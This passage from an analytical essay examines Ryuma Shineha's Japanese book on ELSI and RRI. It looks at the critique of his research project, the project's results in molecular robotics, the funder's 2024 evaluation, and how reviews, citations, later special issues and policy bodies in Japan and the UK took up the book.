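Critics use the word "ELSIfication" for ethical work that merely gives a technology a seal of approval. Shineha acknowledges this danger in the final report, noting that scholars who practise ELSI or RRI without reflection can lose their critical attitude to science. The project was open to this charge because its members worked closely with the scientists they studied and counted the scientists' trust as an achievement.

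The team responded with an "RRI ethnography", a close description of its own practice from the inside, begun by Sho Morishita, one of its younger researchers. Morishita examined how scholars from the humanities and social sciences turn themselves into "ELSI/RRI researchers", how they can become estranged from their own expertise, and how they absorb the norms of responsible research. Early results suggested that these scholars needed to feel able to use their own disciplines fully, and that their presence sometimes mattered even when they found the collaboration unsatisfying.

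An ethnography can reveal a compromise that a project report would leave out. But Morishita was a member of the team he described, and documenting how scholars lose their independence does not give them the power to object. The reply therefore addresses the complaint about unreflective practice better than the complaint about approval.

Shineha and four colleagues, including Smith and Kawamura, later described the limits of their position more bluntly in *The Soba Restaurant and the Oyster Bar* (August 2026), which drew on their work with molecular roboticists in Japan and synthetic biologists in Britain. Scientists and engineers controlled many of the places where they met the social scientists, and existing assumptions limited what the social scientists could do there. Even at events they had designed, the social scientists struggled to challenge established practices. The most critical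 and productive conversations often took place on the edges of formal events, including in the two restaurants of the title.

This is a problem for a method that depends on workshops and planned deliberation, because an organiser can hardly schedule the frank conversation that follows a workshop. The introduction to the same special issue, *Welcome toトピアTopia!*, also describes pressure on STS researchers to do "rote service work" when funders require RRI. It recommends "alternative practices" that people adapt to their own setting, rather than best practices exported from elsewhere.

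Artificial intelligence has a small place in this body of work, and Shineha's outline of the book does not list it as a case. His project touched on AI through neuroscience. Under a government research programme, the team contributed to guidelines on AI that infers what people perceive from brain data. *Two Tales of Long-term Collaboration*, a paper by Ema and Calvert in the special issue, compares social scientists' involvement in AI in Japan and synthetic biology in Britain. In a talk on the same comparison, *Responsible research and innovation as long-term collaboration*, they said that the ELSI label had been productive for STS research on AI in Japan but could constrain work on synthetic biology in Britain. They favoured long, informal collaborations in which all the disciplines share responsibility, rather than scientists delegating it to the STS researcher.

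### What changed in the research itself

The clearest changes came in molecular robotics. Roboticists took part in the public dialogues and then discussed what the dialogues meant for their work. Together with the social scientists, they began drafting guidelines for basic research that would cover the issues raised by citizens and scientists. People in the field also tried to bring ELSI and RRI into BIOMOD, an international student competition.

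These are changes in how scientists discuss and regulate their research. Shineha's final report does not describe scientists abandoning an experiment or changing a research aim because of the assessment. Such effects might take longer than three and a half years to appear, and draft guidelines could still produce them. On the evidence so far, however, the project did more to identify concerns than to redirect research. ELSI work in general faces this difficulty. According to a Keio University article, nobody has found an answer that satisfies everyone on how such work should influence research, and scientists often fear that it will cause delays.

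RISTEX, the funder, evaluated the project favourably overall in May 2024. It judged the results sufficient and praised the publications, management and training of young researchers. Many other projects had used the project as an example. Several of its younger members had moved on to new academic posts, which matters because people learn the method largely by doing it.

The evaluators had reservations about the method. They wanted the team to set out the structure of its assessment model, with supporting evidence, and to think harder about how deliberation should work. They noted that the team had not used NutShell to repeat its assessments as planned. They also asked whether a project covering so many fields had studied each one thoroughly, and warned of the limits of basing governance on the words citizens used in surveys and dialogues.

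The evaluators also questioned whether others could do the same work, because they thought the project's flexible management had depended heavily on the abilities and experience of Shineha and his colleagues. Shineha had set out to produce a manual to share this know-how. The team published discussion tools and working papers during the project, but his final report still lists publishing the assessment method as a future task.

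## How has the book been received and used in Japan?

In the final report to the funder of his RRI project, Shineha called the book a "standard text" (標準的テキスト) covering the debates on ELSI and RRI, and counted it among the project's main results. This was his own assessment, made within six months of the book's publication, since the report lists as still in press a chapter that appeared in December 2020. By then, few teachers could have assigned the book and few other scholars could have relied on it, as they would a standard text.

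He was more guarded about practical results, reporting that the project's planned guidelines on RRI for regenerative medicine were unfinished. Guidelines adopted by a scientific society would have been firmer evidence of use.

### Reviews and citations

No published review of the book has been found. The journal of the Japanese Society for Science and Technology Studies (JSSTS) is a likely place for one, but the two reviews in *『科学技術社会論研究』第21号* (2023) ("Journal of Science and Technology Studies", volume 21) are of other books. Minori Kokado reviewed a study of male infertility, and Naoya Nagaishi reviewed a collection on STS edited by Aiko Hibino, Mai Suzuki and Masato Fukushima. The lack of a review is only weak evidence of indifference, since two reviews per issue can't cover most of what the field publishes.

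Citations are better evidence of how other scholars use the book. In a footnote on the criteria for assessing RRI, Enomoto treats it as a reference work that already covers a subject he does not want to cover himself. Scholars use standard texts this way, and this use fits Shineha's stated wish to give the Japanese debate a common base, but one footnote is not enough to show that the practice is widespread. Shineha also cites the book in his own 2021 paper, but that is not evidence of how others received it.

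General readers can also borrow the book from public libraries. The National Diet Library lists copies in the prefectural libraries of Aomori, Akita, Tottori and Okayama, among others, but these listings don't show whether people borrow them.

### What Shineha did next

Shineha himself was involved in much of the later activity around these ideas. In 2022 he introduced a special issue on ELSI and RRI in *研究 技術 計画*, the journal of the Japanese society for research and innovation studies. He presented its seven articles as a sketch of the Japanese discussion and conceded that they could not represent all of it. He drew attention to the contributors, some of whom were scientists and engineers working in research and development. Some articles reported joint research with companies. He thought readers would sense "the budding of a new movement" that went beyond earlier debates.

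By 2022, some of the outsiders Shineha wrote the book for were writing about ELSI and RRI themselves, but they may not have come to the subject through the book. An engineer might start work on ELSI because a funder asked for it or because a social scientist joined the laboratory, as happened in molecular robotics. Shineha also expressed his optimism while introducing an issue to its readers.

He had presented the same themes to his own field a little earlier, at the JSSTS twentieth-anniversary conference in 2021, which brought together speakers on STS in Japan, the United States, Europe, Korea and China. His contribution, "Science & Technology Policies and RRI Practices by Japanese STS Communities", combined the subjects of the book's first and last parts. The published proceedings also include a panel on how STS might connect with research on innovation policy, which suggests that scholars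 in the two fields were still looking for common ground a year after Shineha's book covered both subjects.

In 2025 Shineha co-edited a textbook, *ELSI入門* ("Introduction to ELSI"). The title is a little surprising because he had spent years describing the move from ELSI to RRI, but it may simply reflect which abbreviation Japanese students and scientists recognise. The textbook also gives teachers a newer introduction to some of the same topics, which makes it harder for the 2020 book to remain the standard one. In November 2025 Shineha was still showing the earlier book's outline to the society whose journal had published the special issue.

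### The Japan–UK articles

In 2026 the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society* devoted an issue (volume 20, issue 2) to RRI in Japan and the United Kingdom. Its introduction is written as a visitor's guide to an imaginary island holiday park. The island setting suits its case for locally adapted "alternative practices", which rests on the claim that nobody can discuss RRI as a programme without saying where it is happening.

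This resembles the book's account of RRI as trial and error in many countries, but the 2026 issue is hardly a response to the book. The report in which he called the book a standard text also records his project's participation in a University of Edinburgh workshop entitled "Developing 'Alternative Practices' for Responsible Research and Innovation in the UK and Japan", so the collaboration and even its slogan existed by 2020. The book and the special issue originated at about the same time among overlapping groups of people, but the issue appeared six years later.

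Two of the articles return to subjects that the book or its parent project touched on. *Histories of Scientific Responsibility in Japan and the United Kingdom*, by Fujigaki, Shineha and colleagues, takes up responsibility, the concept that Shineha said his project had neglected. Yuko Fujigaki had compared Japanese and European ideas of responsibility in 2023, and the new article adds two British-based co-authors, Robert Smith and Steve Sturdy. The other article, *The Rise of Public Engagement in Japan and the UK*, is a dialogue between the two countries that reconsiders "conventional narratives" of how engagement developed. Part II of the book covers the history of science communication, so a revised account of engagement could make that part outdated. The issue also makes Japanese experience available in English to British readers, most of whom could not read the book in Japanese.

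### Policy bodies

In 2021, CRDS published its guide for natural scientists and its paper on transforming innovation, which both have much in common with the book. The paper's title begins with "from ELSI to RRI" (ELSIからRRIへ), which Shineha had used a year earlier as the title of Part III.

CRDS may not have taken the sequence from the book. Yoshizawa's "Beyond ELSI" article had been available to Japanese readers since 2013, and CRDS's staff could also have read von Schomberg or Stilgoe and colleagues directly. Japanese philosophers were also discussing the idea before 2020. In May 2018, a group at Kobe University led a public workshop on RRI at the annual meeting of the Philosophical Association of Japan, and Shineha spoke there as a participant.

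Influence is hard to trace in such a small community. Yoshizawa was a colleague of Shineha's, and the two presented joint work on real-time technology assessment in 2018 and 2019. An official who picked up these ideas at a seminar might have heard them from either man, or found them in the European papers that both had read. Use of the phrase "responsible science and technology governance" would be better evidence of influence, because Shineha put it forward as his own proposal, but CRDS's title refers to "transforming science, technology and innovation" instead. Without a citation or an account from CRDS's staff of what they read, the similarity is evidence of shared ideas, but not of influence in either direction.

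The dates also suggest that the book didn't prompt RISTEX's interest. RISTEX had been funding Shineha's research since 2017, and it is unlikely to have designed the ELSI programme behind his second project and chosen among applicants in the three months after the book came out. If Shineha influenced RISTEX, he probably did so through the research it funded.

RISTEX and the scholars also wanted somewhat different things. In its 2024 evaluation of Shineha's project, RISTEX said it had hoped for a more universal model for identifying ELSI and RRI issues that would work across technologies and take account of Japan's particular features. It had also wanted the team to look more deeply at innovation and business design. A funder has good reason to want a method that other teams can use, but the "alternative practices" of the 2026 special issue are much harder to turn into one.
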